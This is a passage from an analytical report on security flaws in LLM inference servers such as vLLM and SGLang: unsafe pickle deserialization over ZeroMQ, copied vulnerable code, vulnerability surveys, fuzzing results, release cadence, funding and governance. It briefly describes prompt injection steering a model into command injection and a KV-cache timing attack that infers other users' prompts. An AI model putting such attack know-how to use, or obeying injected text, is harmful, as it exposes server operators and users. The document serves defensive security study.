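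According to both accounts, V1 was safe and had become the default. But "fixed" is misleading, because anyone who had deliberately kept V0 was still exposed after the advisory came out. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, presumably because it no longer contained the vulnerable code.

The new engine probably wasn't a response to the flaw either. In its review of 2024, vLLM's team said that rapid growth had made the code more complex, and that it had spent the second half of the year redesigning the core to keep it maintainable. Better security seems to have been a side effect. This somewhat supports the idea that software improves as it matures, although here it took a deliberate redesign.

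The maintainers had a decent case for not fixing V0. The flaw affected only installations that split a model across several machines, which they believed to be uncommon. The secondary machines connected to the main one and unpickled what it sent them, so an attacker first had to control the main machine or divert traffic on the local network. OSV rates the flaw 8.0, or "high", while Oligo calls it critical.

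The vLLM maintainers did fix a more dangerous flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes the same combination of pickle and ZeroMQ in the code that connects vLLM to Mooncake, a separate system for moving cached data between machines. The ZeroMQ sockets accepted connections on every network interface. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18216* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10 and reports a fix in version 0.8.5. The maintainers repaired the flaw that outsiders could reach and left the one that was harder to exploit and to repair. This looks more like a judgement about risk and effort than ignorance or indifference. However, the maintainers would have had to do the repair, while users of the old engine bore most of the remaining risk.

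### SGLang after the disclosure

SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but similar flaws kept appearing. Before Oligo published its account, GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) recorded unsafe deserialization in the part of SGLang that updates a model's weights, and noted that the developers hadn't replied to an early warning.

In March 2026, Orca Security, another security company, described three more flaws involving pickle. Two were in network services, one that generates images and other media and one that divides work between machines. The third was in a script for replaying crash records. Orca reported that the maintainers hadn't responded and that no patch existed. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published its own notice on 12 March and by 7 April had added that version 0.5.10 dealt with all three.

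More reports followed that summer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026) describes a scheduler for media generation that accepted messages on every network interface by default and unpickled them. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another open socket, in an optional backup feature for very large models. Again there was no patch and no reply. The notice credited the maintainers with starting to replace pickle with msgpack throughout the program, but the setting that controlled this still enabled pickle by default.

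The maintainers had also tried to make pickle itself safer. A further CERT/CC notice, which TheNote's *VU#281278* summarises, describes an unpickler that blocks a list of dangerous functions, and reports that attackers could bypass it. PyTorch's restricted loader instead allows only functions on an approved list. A blocklist is easier to introduce because it breaks fewer programs, but its developers must think of every function an attacker might use.

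SGLang reached version 1.0.0 on 4 December 2026, almost three years after its first public package. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), an account from the Korean PyTorch community, explains that the release was meant more to make upgrades predictable than to add features. Administrative functions now require a key. However, the release left out two security fixes that the project had announced as part of 1.0, although developers had already added them to the main copy of the code. One lets a server for image models require a key, and the other stops the server from fetching media from private network addresses.

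It is unclear whether version 1.0.0 fixes the vulnerability from July. SGLang's published list of settings doesn't include the pickle setting that CERT/CC named. The developers may have removed the setting along with pickle, or they may never have documented it.

At least some of the maintainers knew about the pattern by November 2025, so ignorance can't fully explain this record. But knowledge in a large project is uneven. The person who writes a new backup feature may never have read a security report about the scheduler, and a reviewer who knows about GPUs may not ask who can reach a socket. An automatic check that rejects any new use of pickle would help more than warning the existing maintainers.

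The number of reports also overstates how much worse SGLang is than its rivals. After Oligo published the pattern, other researchers knew what to look for and which project had incomplete fixes. Some of the 2026 flaws affect only optional features, and the crash script is dangerous only if someone runs it on a file from an attacker.

### Copying and coincidence

Oligo argues that the flaw spread because developers copied code from each other. The evidence is strongest for SGLang. According to Oligo, the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM" and contains the same unsafe logic as the original. Oligo also reports that Modular's server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but doesn't quote a similar label from the code.

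For Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve, Oligo shows only that the code was similar. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, which goes beyond the evidence. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but one of the others may have been written earlier, and Oligo's account doesn't show that any other project copied from Meta.

A shared library could produce the same resemblance without any copying. A developer who wants to pass a Python object through ZeroMQ will soon find `recv_pyobj`, which does that. Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about such functions, and adds that AI coding tools repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. BeyondMachines reports that pyzmq's developers added explicit warnings in response to the Llama Stack case. Those warnings can help people who look up the function, but someone who copies a finished file has no reason to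 read them.

Copying is often sensible, since code that has run for months in another project may well be more reliable than a new attempt. The label in SGLang's file also gave proper credit. But a copied file doesn't record all the assumptions behind the original. vLLM's maintainers could tell users to keep a particular set of machines on a private network. A developer who adapts the file for another program may connect it to different machines, and that program's users won't see vLLM's advice.

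As Wolter and Veeramacheneni pointed out, each copy also needs its own fix. vLLM's advisory names only vLLM, so a tool that checks SGLang's dependencies wouldn't flag the copied file. When vLLM changed its default engine, SGLang's copy stayed as it was. Labels such as "Adapted from vLLM" partly help, because maintainers who find a flaw can search public code for them and warn the projects that used the file.

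The pattern has also continued to appear in projects where nobody has documented copying. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* describes a July 2026 report of the same pyzmq function in LMDeploy, another inference server. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) described a similar problem in LMCache, which stores and shares the KV cache, and reported that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6, so a fix had apparently been released or was coming.

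### Whether academic origins mattered

Four of Oligo's six projects came from companies and had the same flaw as the two from universities, so the mistake doesn't require a background in academic research. Such a background could still make the mistake more likely, but we can't tell from these cases, because Oligo chose them for having the flaw and doesn't list the servers it examined and found safe. The academic projects did much worse if Oligo checked 20 company projects and only two academic ones, but much better if it checked four company projects and 20 academic ones. The SGLang paper names Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference as a leading server alongside vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. It isn't among the six, and Oligo doesn't say whether it was checked.

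Oligo also has a commercial interest, and its article ends by explaining how its product detects such attacks. The flaws are real, since Meta, NVIDIA and Modular all changed their code and vLLM's advisory confirms the problem there. Oligo's interest is more likely to have affected what the article emphasises, such as the thousands of open sockets or the long list of well-known companies that have adopted SGLang. Oligo doesn't show that any of those companies ran SGLang in a vulnerable way.

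The responses differed more than the flaws did. Meta, NVIDIA and Modular repaired software they offered to customers or outside developers, while Microsoft did not repair a research prototype. An employer's resources may therefore matter less than whether anyone is responsible for the program as a product. Six projects are too few to establish this, though, and the repairs weren't equally difficult. vLLM's maintainers called their repair invasive, while Modular's took little time, according to Oligo.

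Even in vLLM, the flaw doesn't seem to date from the original research code. OSV traces it to version 0.5.2, well after version 0.2.5, which the SGLang researchers tested. By the end of 2024, vLLM had more than 15 full-time contributors from at least six organisations, so it was already changing from a university project into an industrial one around the time the flaw entered the code. Its developers may still have trusted every machine on the network, as people do in a laboratory, but so did the developers of PyTorch, which came from Meta.

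Oligo blames a culture in which "performance is king" and developers move too fast to examine the code they borrow. The vLLM and SGLang papers do compare their systems with rivals on throughput, but Oligo doesn't report asking any developer why they chose pickle. Modular's quick switch to msgpack suggests that it, at least, could have used a safe format from the start with little extra time. Its developers may not have noticed that a stranger could send the message.

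## Vulnerability records and the effect of release speed

Oligo blamed ShadowMQ on developers moving too fast, but it described only projects that had the flaw. Public vulnerability records cover far more projects and show which mistakes are common, but not how rushed the developers were. The best evidence on haste comes from outside machine learning. It concerns a web browser whose developers began releasing a new version every six weeks.

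### Familiar weaknesses

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms connected with large language models (LLMs), such as "llm", "openai" and "vllm". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. About 65% had a severity of high or critical, and about 20% had no fix when the researchers collected the data. These were the six most common weaknesses:

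| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | Make the program run code they supply | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Run code through a saved object, such as a pickle | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Add instructions to a command that the program builds | 22 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | Do the same with an operating system command | 19 |
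| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Run a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Reach files outside the intended folder | 18 |

All six are old problems, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of code-level weakness. This fits the explanation that AI software has the usual faults of young software. But they had no matching sample of advisories for other software, so they can't say whether unsafe deserialization, for example, is unusually common in AI projects.

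Their method would also have made a new class of vulnerability hard to find, because advisories are labelled from the existing CWE catalogue and an unfamiliar flaw will probably get the nearest familiar label. To see what these labels leave out, the researchers reclassified 100 of the advisories using a list of ten risks to LLM applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Supply chain risks, which come from other people's models, tools and packages, appeared in 44. Another 20 involved a model with permission to do more than it should, and 18 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes what the model does.

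These risks often occur together. In one advisory, an attacker's text could influence what a model passed to a tool, which then put that output into a command. The flaw in the code is ordinary command injection, but a programmer who distrusts text from strangers may still trust the output of a model that has read it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly divides 116 vulnerabilities into "LLM-in-the-loop" and "LLM-ecosystem" types.

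Weak access control is more prominent in the tools that put trained models into service. *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects* (Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang) examined 149 vulnerabilities in 12 such projects and rated 68 of them high or critical. Of the 149, 62.4% let someone gain access without permission. For example, Apache Airflow, which runs sequences of tasks such as preparing data and then training a model, gave every user unnecessary privileges by default. This flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the developers fixed it by changing one line so that the default refused everyone access. A deadline is a poor explanation for a one-line setting, and the developers may have wanted new users to get started easily.

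Most of the 12 projects already used code review and static analysis, so these practices didn't prevent all the flaws. They may have prevented others, which wouldn't appear in the records. Fuzzing was the least common of the five practices that Rahman and colleagues looked for. It uses a program to generate huge numbers of varied inputs and check whether they cause failures.

### Flaws that few people look for

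Ordinary bug reports contain little information about security. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 929 bugs that users and developers of five inference servers had reported by December 2024. About 65% were crashes. None of the 28 root causes is a security category, although ten cases involved a failure to check or interpret incoming requests properly. An unsafe loader works normally until someone attacks it, so it is unlikely to prompt an ordinary bug report.

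The study gives some idea of where the pressure to support new models causes trouble. Servers need separate adaptations for each type of model, and Liu and colleagues traced 65 cases to an incompatible model, only about 6% of the causes they recorded. Problems with particular types of hardware or the software that controls it were about twice as common, at 138 cases. The five servers came from universities, companies and an open-source group, and the mix of causes was similar in all of them. Academic origins therefore don't seem to produce a distinctive kind of bug, though they could still affect the number of bugs.

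*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for security flaws in inference servers. These servers save time by processing many users' requests together and reusing parts of the KV cache. The fuzzer varies the contents of requests and when they arrive, overlap and stop. In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang, it found 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVEs.

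The most worrying type let one user's request corrupt the reply to another user. The victim received a fluent reply containing, for example, a wrong number, and the server reported no error. The attacker apparently couldn't control what the wrong answer said, because changing the text of the attacking request didn't change it.

Another flaw let a single client starve other users' requests. Before the attack, the test server began answering a typical request in about 12 milliseconds. During a 47-minute attack in which the client sent one request at a time, only 16 of the other users' requests received even a first token. Service returned to normal when the attack stopped. The fuzzer also found a way to crash SGLang in about two minutes by combining requests that were each harmless alone.

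Zhao and colleagues consider this a distinct kind of target that existing tests mostly miss. The underlying mistakes, such as reusing out-of-date data, also occur in other software that many people share. But here they arise from the sharing that makes inference servers fast, so competition to make servers faster may create flaws even if nobody rushes the release. The fuzzer's quick results also suggest that few people had tested the servers this way before.

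### Why counts can't rank projects

*Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, an article by the software security company JFrog, contrasts 15 critical CVEs in MLflow with two in Jenkins, an established tool for building and testing software, and attributes the difference to the immaturity of machine learning. That may well be part of the explanation, but CVE counts also depend on how many people search each project for vulnerabilities and what they earn from it.

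In 2023, Protect AI bought huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in open-source software. Huntr now covers only AI projects. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) reports that the site offers more for flaws in these projects than it used to offer for flaws in software in general.

Ayala and Garcia also found that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating remained unfixed, compared with 0.3% of the flaws in other software. This gap is not strong evidence that AI maintainers neglect security. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023, while most of the AI reports came later, so maintainers had more time to fix the older flaws. In between, huntr also changed its owner and its focus.

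The share of flaws left unfixed is very different in other samples. It is about 20% in Shifat and colleagues' data. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports 3.1% for flaws in the packages that LLM projects depend on. Popularity may explain part of the difference, since the same study found that fixed flaws tended to be in projects with more GitHub stars. A widely used package has more people to find and repair its flaws, so it can have a long list of CVEs and still be a fairly safe choice.

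A low count can be just as misleading. In May 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, listed only one advisory for SGLang's Python packages, which had nearly 15.7 million downloads a month. By then, GitLab and Orca Security had described at least four flaws in SGLang between them, so the index was evidently incomplete. Larger databases are incomplete too. Ayala and Garcia found that the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains, was missing 44.4% of the CVEs in their AI sample.

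A fair comparison would require searching each project equally thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues came close to this by running the same fuzzer on vLLM and SGLang for the same time. They report 15 flaws in total, but their table lists only 13, with eight in vLLM and five in SGLang. Even if the table were complete, a difference of three would be too small to rank the projects. The fuzzer also doesn't test for problems such as unsafe pickle loading.

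### How vLLM prepares a release

These records don't show how quickly the developers wrote the flawed code, but vLLM's developers have described how quickly they work now. In July 2026, Kevin Luu of Inferact, the company that vLLM's maintainers founded, explained the project's release process in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*. The project had accepted 1,918 commits (recorded changes to the code) in June, or about 64 a day. If a security specialist spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 32 hours a day. Many changes don't affect security, so a sensible team would review only some of them, but someone must still decide which ones to review.

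Since November 2025, vLLM's developers have aimed to publish a new version every two weeks. On a Monday, the release manager picks a recent state of the code that has done well in the tests. Developers can add selected changes until Wednesday, and after that only fixes for problems in the planned release. Every candidate for release must pass three gates:

- The full test suite has 266 jobs, which check the program's parts on many kinds of hardware.
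- Performance tests measure, for example, how soon an answer starts and how quickly it continues.
- Accuracy tests check whether models still answer questions correctly, including problems in mathematics.

If no candidate passes by the end of the week, the project delays the release rather than shipping whatever it has.

The performance and accuracy gates are recent. In May 2026, vLLM 0.20.0 was released with two faults that the ordinary tests had missed. One broke an OpenAI model on certain NVIDIA hardware, and the other badly slowed a DeepSeek model. The developers had to publish two emergency patches within days, then built tests that would have caught both faults. A slow server annoys its users at once, so developers have a stronger reason to prevent a repeat than to secure an open socket, which may not bother anyone for years.

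Luu doesn't mention a security gate, but vLLM may still have one. The post is about stability, and the maintainers may check security elsewhere. Some details do suggest attention to security. For example, all the project's build machines can read a shared store of compiled code, but only those that build the main version can write to it. This restriction should make it harder for someone to slip harmful code into a release by proposing a change, although Luu doesn't give security as the reason for it.

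Companies that redistribute the software can add their own checks. NVIDIA's *SGLang Release Notes* direct users to security scans of the SGLang packages it prepares and to its assessment of some of the flaws listed. These scans help find known vulnerabilities, but they wouldn't necessarily catch a new one in SGLang's own code.

### Racing to support new models

A regular release schedule can't remove every deadline for inference servers, because the companies that make models choose when to release them. Servers that can run a popular model on the day it comes out have an advantage over those that take another week. Both vLLM and SGLang advertise this as day-0 support.

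Between 20 August and 12 November 2026, vLLM's blog published 50 posts, none of them about security. Nine announced day-0 support for a model, all in the four weeks from 15 October. Thirty-seven posts, including some of the day-0 announcements, carried the performance tag.

SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* page lists eight models for the same period. It lists 46 for 2026 up to early November, or about one a week, and 18 of those arrived between 19 January and 24 February. None of the eight is among the nine in vLLM's announcements, but the two servers may still have supported some of the same models at release. For example, a vLLM post from October describes improvements "since day 0" to its support for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is on SGLang's list.

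SGLang's developers also write for the blog of LMSYS, the organisation that hosts the project. The blog published 33 posts from 5 May to 2 December 2025. Four mentioned support for a model from the day it was released, and none had a title about security, even though Oligo published its findings in November. SGLang's documentation site has since listed a security update about keeping users' requests separate.

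These counts are better evidence of what attracts users than of how developers spend their time. Projects usually announce security fixes in advisories, and few people would choose an inference server because its blog discussed security. But the counts fit the version of Jo's model in which developers compete on speed and new models instead of security.

It is less clear that day-0 support means rushed code. Thinking Machines, Mistral and other model developers helped to write some of vLLM's announcements, so the work may have started well before the launch. But the nine announcements came on seven different dates, in a period when a two-week schedule would produce only two or three releases. Developers must therefore finish some of this work early or deliver it outside the regular schedule. It is not known whether this work gets less careful review as a result. None of the vulnerability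 studies checked whether flaws cluster around model launches, as the haste explanation predicts.

The pressure also affects people who share models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* describes "rapid hype cycles", in which one important model leads to thousands of adapted versions. Only 2% to 4% of models on Hugging Face and two similar sites need custom code, but that is still around 45,000 repositories whose code runs when someone loads the model. An unsafe loading script can therefore spread widely in the weeks after a launch, though the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

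### When Firefox began to release faster

Faster releases may not make software less secure. Until 2011, a new version of Mozilla's Firefox browser could spend a year in early testing and another in beta. Mozilla then began releasing a new version every six weeks. Many security specialists would have expected this to make the browser less secure. The US Department of Homeland Security had judged that six of the 14 principles behind this style of development could harm security and that only two might help.

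Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) tested the expectation in *Moving Targets* by comparing Mozilla's rapid releases with its extended releases, which it offered to organisations that wanted fewer changes. An extended release kept the same features for about a year and received little except security fixes. The two lines started from the same code and had the same developers and many of the same attackers, so comparing them rules out many other explanations for a difference. The study covered versions 10 to 20 of the rapid release, from January 2012 to April 2013, and the extended releases of the same period.

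| | Rapid release | Extended release |
|---|---|---|
| New features | Every six weeks | About once a year |
| Average amount of code added | 290,000 lines per version | 4,700 lines per update |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 465 | 420 |

The rapid release had about 11% more disclosed vulnerabilities, although its developers had added far more code. Of its 465 vulnerabilities, 420 also affected the extended release. Only five of the other 45 came from a version that was still the latest when they were disclosed. New code surely contained flaws, but people rarely found them within its first six weeks.

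Clark and colleagues attribute this to a grace period. Attackers have to learn how unfamiliar code works before they can find its weak points, and by then the developers may have replaced it. Attackers therefore find more vulnerabilities in old code they already know. If this is right, frequent changes can protect users for a while, and reusing old code carries a hidden risk.

Mozilla's overall rate of disclosure rose from an average of 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks before the change to 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the new schedule, because the numbers varied widely and most of the flaws were in older code. More people may also have been looking for vulnerabilities by then. The comparison between the two lines is more reliable because both existed at the same time.

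That comparison is also imperfect, because the figure of 45 leaves out some flaws that developers introduced under the rapid schedule. About once a year, Mozilla made a new extended release out of the current rapid one. A flaw introduced in version 12 would at first affect only the rapid line, but after November 2012 it would also be in the new extended release, version 17. If a researcher found it then, it would count as shared by both lines. The omission is probably too small to reverse the result, because on average about 75% of the flaws affecting each rapid version dated from before the change.

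The grace period also makes the result harder to interpret. If new flaws take a long time to find, a study that ends after two years will miss many of them. Version 19 had 35 flaws of its own, and 70% of them became known only when version 21 appeared 12 weeks later. The study is good evidence that rapid releases didn't expose Firefox's users to many more known flaws at the time, but weaker evidence that the new code was as safe as the old.

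### Why frequent releases might help

Clark and colleagues measured the results of the change to rapid releases, while Jesse Ruderman, in *Rapid releases and security* (2011), described its effects from inside Mozilla. Developers rush to finish their features before the deadline when the next version is a year away, but they can wait for the next version if it is six weeks away. Security reviewers also benefit because work reaches them steadily. Ruderman's example of the alternative is twenty reviews in one month. Reviewers can also hold back a doubtful feature with less argument, since the delay is short.

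Luu gives the same reason for vLLM's two-week schedule, and says contributors no longer feel they must hurry to get a change into the next release. This directly challenges the idea that frequent releases are a sign of haste. Both accounts come from people who supported the schedules they describe, but the argument is sensible and doesn't depend on anything specific to browsers.

Ruderman also saw a drawback, because Mozilla normally put its security fixes into public code 12 to 18 weeks before most users received them. An attacker could work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who were still waiting. A shorter schedule reduces this danger. At vLLM, a fix added to the public code should reach a release within about three weeks, or sooner if developers publish an emergency patch. But the fix protects only those who install the new version, and a company that has carefully tested one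 version of its inference server may be reluctant to change it every two weeks.

### Is a browser a fair comparison?

Firefox released new versions frequently, but each change first spent six weeks in development, six in stabilisation and six in beta testing, and anyone could examine the code throughout. At vLLM, a change accepted on a Sunday could be in a release by the end of that week. The Firefox study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when developers release code a few days after writing it.

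Mozilla also had security staff who used the project's plans to spot features that might need a review, even when the developers hadn't asked for one. It had paid outsiders for reports of flaws since 2004 and was buying about six reports a month. Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that this programme found a quarter of Firefox's vulnerabilities. These efforts may have kept the rapid releases safe, so a project that copies only the schedule may not get the same result.

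vLLM is closer to Firefox than to a typical paper's repository. It has full-time developers, extensive tests and several large companies that depend on it. Most research code has no regular releases at all, and its authors often abandon it, so neither the risks nor the benefits of a fast schedule apply. The comparison is most useful for the few research projects that have become production infrastructure.

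Even for those, the grace period may be shorter than it was for Firefox. An attacker has to understand a browser's rendering code before exploiting it, but can find an unsafe use of pickle by searching a project for `recv_pyobj`, without understanding the rest of the program. Code that developers copied from a rival is also already familiar to attackers, even when it is new to the project.

The evidence on how long flaws stay hidden in Python software is mixed. Shifat and colleagues cite a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, which found that flaws often took more than three years to surface. But *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* found that many flaws were disclosed within months of their introduction. If the longer estimate is right for vLLM, the code its developers accepted in June 2026 may not have a full vulnerability record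 until 2029. AI tools that find bugs could shorten that delay.

How often a project releases software and how carefully it checks new features are separate choices. Firefox combined frequent releases with security reviews. A project could also release once a year without ever checking who can connect to a new socket. Its users would be exposed to the flaw later, but they would also wait longer for the fix. If vLLM or SGLang has too little security review, releasing less often wouldn't by itself add more.

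Some checks would hardly slow a release. Static analysis can flag a new use of pickle in seconds, while vLLM's existing tests take one or two hours for each proposed change. Other checks need a reviewer with time to think. A simple search would not have found the flaw that mixed up different users' answers, because finding it meant considering how several optimisations behave together. Day-0 support could do the most harm if developers add a new way of sharing the cache for one model and the launch date arrives before anyone has worked through the consequences.

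## Which incentives changed when AI became commercial

Careful review of a new feature takes people with time to spare, and university projects rarely have the money to employ them. vLLM and SGLang now have the money, because in 2026 investors put a total of $250 million into two companies that the projects' maintainers had founded.

### What the investors are paying for

Inferact, the vLLM company, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). Its backers included a fund at UC Berkeley, whose laboratory developed vLLM. RadixArk, the SGLang company, followed in May, reporting $100 million of funding and a valuation of $400 million in its launch announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) attributes the valuation to the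 *Wall Street Journal*.

Neither Inferact's published plans for vLLM nor RadixArk's for SGLang mention security. Inferact plans to make vLLM faster and to support new types of model and more hardware. It also seems to be preparing a paid version that it would run for customers, and one of its job adverts mentions monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery. RadixArk's plans are similar, and its announcement advertises support for almost every family of open models from the day of release. Companies write such announcements to impress investors and customers, so the plans are weak evidence of how Inferact and RadixArk will spend their money. But several of RadixArk's backers, including NVIDIA and AMD, sell the chips that SGLang runs on, so they have an obvious interest in its speed on those chips.

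Security staff would take up little of this money. Ten specialists at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 3% of what Inferact raised and 4% of what RadixArk raised. If these projects still have too few security reviewers, lack of money is no longer a good explanation.

Money hasn't solved the problem immediately, either. CERT/CC's report about SGLang in July, two months after RadixArk launched, went unanswered, though two months is too soon to judge a new company.

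### Who pays vLLM's developers

Companies were paying for work on vLLM well before Inferact existed. In July 2024, vLLM (2024) listed UC Berkeley among the groups maintaining the project, alongside companies such as Amazon's cloud business, IBM, Databricks and Roblox. Two years later, Luu thanked 60 people for helping with testing and releases, and grouped them by employer. Red Hat had 15, while Inferact, Meta and NVIDIA had seven each. Two people were independent, and none were listed under a university.

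Partner companies also provide the machines for testing vLLM, a fleet "worth millions of dollars a year". If AMD provides machines and engineers, vLLM will probably run better on AMD's chips. A more secure vLLM would also help AMD's customers, but it would help NVIDIA's customers just as much. Security is therefore closer to a public good, so we should expect companies to pay less for it than for support of their own hardware.

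vLLM's *Committers* page, which briefly describes the 61 active committers (the people who can accept changes), fits this prediction. Six work on AMD hardware, eight have "performance" in their description, and one has "security". The descriptions are only summaries, and a committer who looks after the network code may spend a lot of time on security without having it in their description. Still, one specialist can't review much of a project that accepts 64 changes a day.

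vLLM's *Governance Process* document is more direct about priorities: "System performance is our top priority." The other design values are ease of use, wide support for models and hardware, readiness for production, and ease of extension. Security isn't on the list, though someone could reasonably include it under readiness for production.

The same document describes how a contributor becomes a committer. One typical route is to make a measurable improvement in performance or reliability that many people adopt. Another is to maintain one part of the program for a long time, which is presumably how a security specialist would qualify. Committer status is a kind of credit, much like citations, and it is easier to earn for a speedup that everyone can measure than for preventing an attack.

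### A team to handle reports

vLLM has had a vulnerability management team since around the end of 2024. Russell Bryant, an engineer at Red Hat, proposed it in *Create a vulnerability management team* (2024), and Simon Mo, one of vLLM's project leads, approved the proposal that December. At first the two of them were the only members, according to an early version of vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page. The current version lists four.

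The vLLM team decides whether a reported flaw is real, works on a fix with the person who reported it and the maintainers, and publishes an advisory. In August 2025 it also began warning some organisations about flaws before publishing the advisory. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) limited these warnings at first to distributors of open-source operating systems. Their customers can get a fix sooner, while a company that downloads vLLM directly learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

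A researcher who finds a flaw in vLLM can now report it to a team. This is a real change from 2020, when some of the companies that Boenisch and colleagues surveyed had nobody in charge of the security of their models. However, the team's published duties begin when a report arrives, and don't include reviewing new features or searching for unreported flaws.

At least two of the four members, Bryant and Huzaifa Sidhpurwala, have used Red Hat email addresses for this work. Red Hat sells an inference server based on vLLM, so it loses customers if vLLM is unsafe. Its role fits Anderson and Moore's prediction that whoever has the most to gain does the security work.

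vLLM also gained a permanent home in 2025, when Berkeley handed it to the PyTorch Foundation. The foundation promises neutral governance and long-term maintenance. This should help with the most obvious weakness of research code, which is that its authors graduate and leave. The joint work that the foundation lists concerns new features and tests of whether vLLM runs on the latest PyTorch. None of it is about security.

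It is uncertain how much a foundation improves security. Kalu and colleagues found better security habits in research software run by communities or foundations than in software run by individuals, but this may be because healthy projects are more likely to join foundations. Communities and foundations also ran only 10.0% of the research software in the catalogue that Kalu and colleagues classified, while individuals, research groups and institutions such as universities ran 82.8%. About half of the catalogue is available through package registries, so anyone can install it with one command. Most research software therefore has users but has had none of the changes made at vLLM.

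### What the security guide leaves to users

The PyTorch Foundation advertises vLLM as having "enterprise-grade security", but vLLM's *Security* guide, which the project's developers maintain, warns that all traffic between the machines in a vLLM installation is insecure by default. The messages are unencrypted. Users must isolate the network themselves, as with PyTorch, and set up a firewall.

Users also have to know what an API key protects. vLLM checks the key, a secret that clients include with their requests, only for web addresses that begin in one of four ways, though an operator might assume that turning it on locks the whole server. Someone without the key can run the same model through another address, `/invocations`. Other unprotected addresses allow a stranger to pause the server or change the model's weights. The developers recommend a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives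 outside requests and passes on only the permitted ones.

Comparing vLLM's *Security* guide with an earlier version shows some progress. The key used to cover only one group of addresses, and one of the main ways to run a model didn't require it but now does. The developers have also limited the size of images and other media, so that a small malicious file can't fill the server's memory. But the list of unprotected control functions has grown from three to nine. Some of the additions may be new features, and others may have existed before anyone documented them.

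Some defaults involve a direct choice between speed and security. vLLM, like SGLang, answers sooner when it can reuse the KV cache from an earlier request that began the same way. An attacker who shares the server can guess how another user's request began, send the guess and time the reply. A quick reply means the guess was right. According to research the guide cites, this works almost perfectly even when the guess is only eight tokens long.

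The defence is a "salt", a secret value that each user adds to their requests so that only requests with the same value share calculations. It is off by default because it makes the server do more work. That is sensible for a company that runs vLLM for its own staff, but a company that serves many customers from one server has to find the setting and turn it on.

Leaving safety to users also assumes that the settings work. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (May 2025) warned customers about a flaw in an experimental feature that moves the KV cache between machines. Operators could choose which network the feature used, but vLLM ignored their choice and listened on every network. An attacker on an untrusted network could therefore run commands on the server, even if the operator had chosen a safe one.

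### Pressure from customers

Red Hat's customers were safer because its products don't turn on multi-machine features by default. According to the bulletin, vLLM heavily emphasizes performance and makes administrators responsible for security. Red Hat can't leave as much to its customers, because they pay for a product that is supposed to be ready to use.

Government rules also seem to affect vLLM through its users. US federal agencies must use cryptography approved under the FIPS standards, and so must many of their suppliers. vLLM's guide now has a long section on this. Developers have added options for approved methods and stopped the program from crashing on computers that block other methods. The guide notes that running on such a computer isn't the same as complying with the standards. The work is hard to explain except as a response to users with these requirements, because it doesn't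 make vLLM faster or add support for new models.

Customers may not demand the security measures that would protect them most. Approved cryptography does not stop a server from loading a hostile file. vLLM still loads files from its cache folders without checking whether anyone has tampered with them, and some of these files are in formats that can run code. A company could satisfy its auditors on cryptography even if other users of the same computer could write to those folders.

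People can now earn bounties through huntr for finding flaws in AI projects, but not every company that profits from these projects offers bounties. Red Hat, for example, doesn't take part in or sponsor a bounty programme. Some large companies provide staff instead. NVIDIA's product security team takes reports of flaws in RAPIDS, a collection of data science libraries, according to the project's *Security* policy.

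Outside audits have also begun. OSTIF, which arranges security reviews of open-source software, describes an audit of ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits carried it out in January and February 2026, with support from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. They focused on how ExecuTorch reads model files and checks the data in them, which research software has often done carelessly. Someone offered vLLM a similar review in a post on its forum, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. The offer received a welcoming reply with details of whom to contact, but it is unclear whether an audit followed.

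### Legal duties

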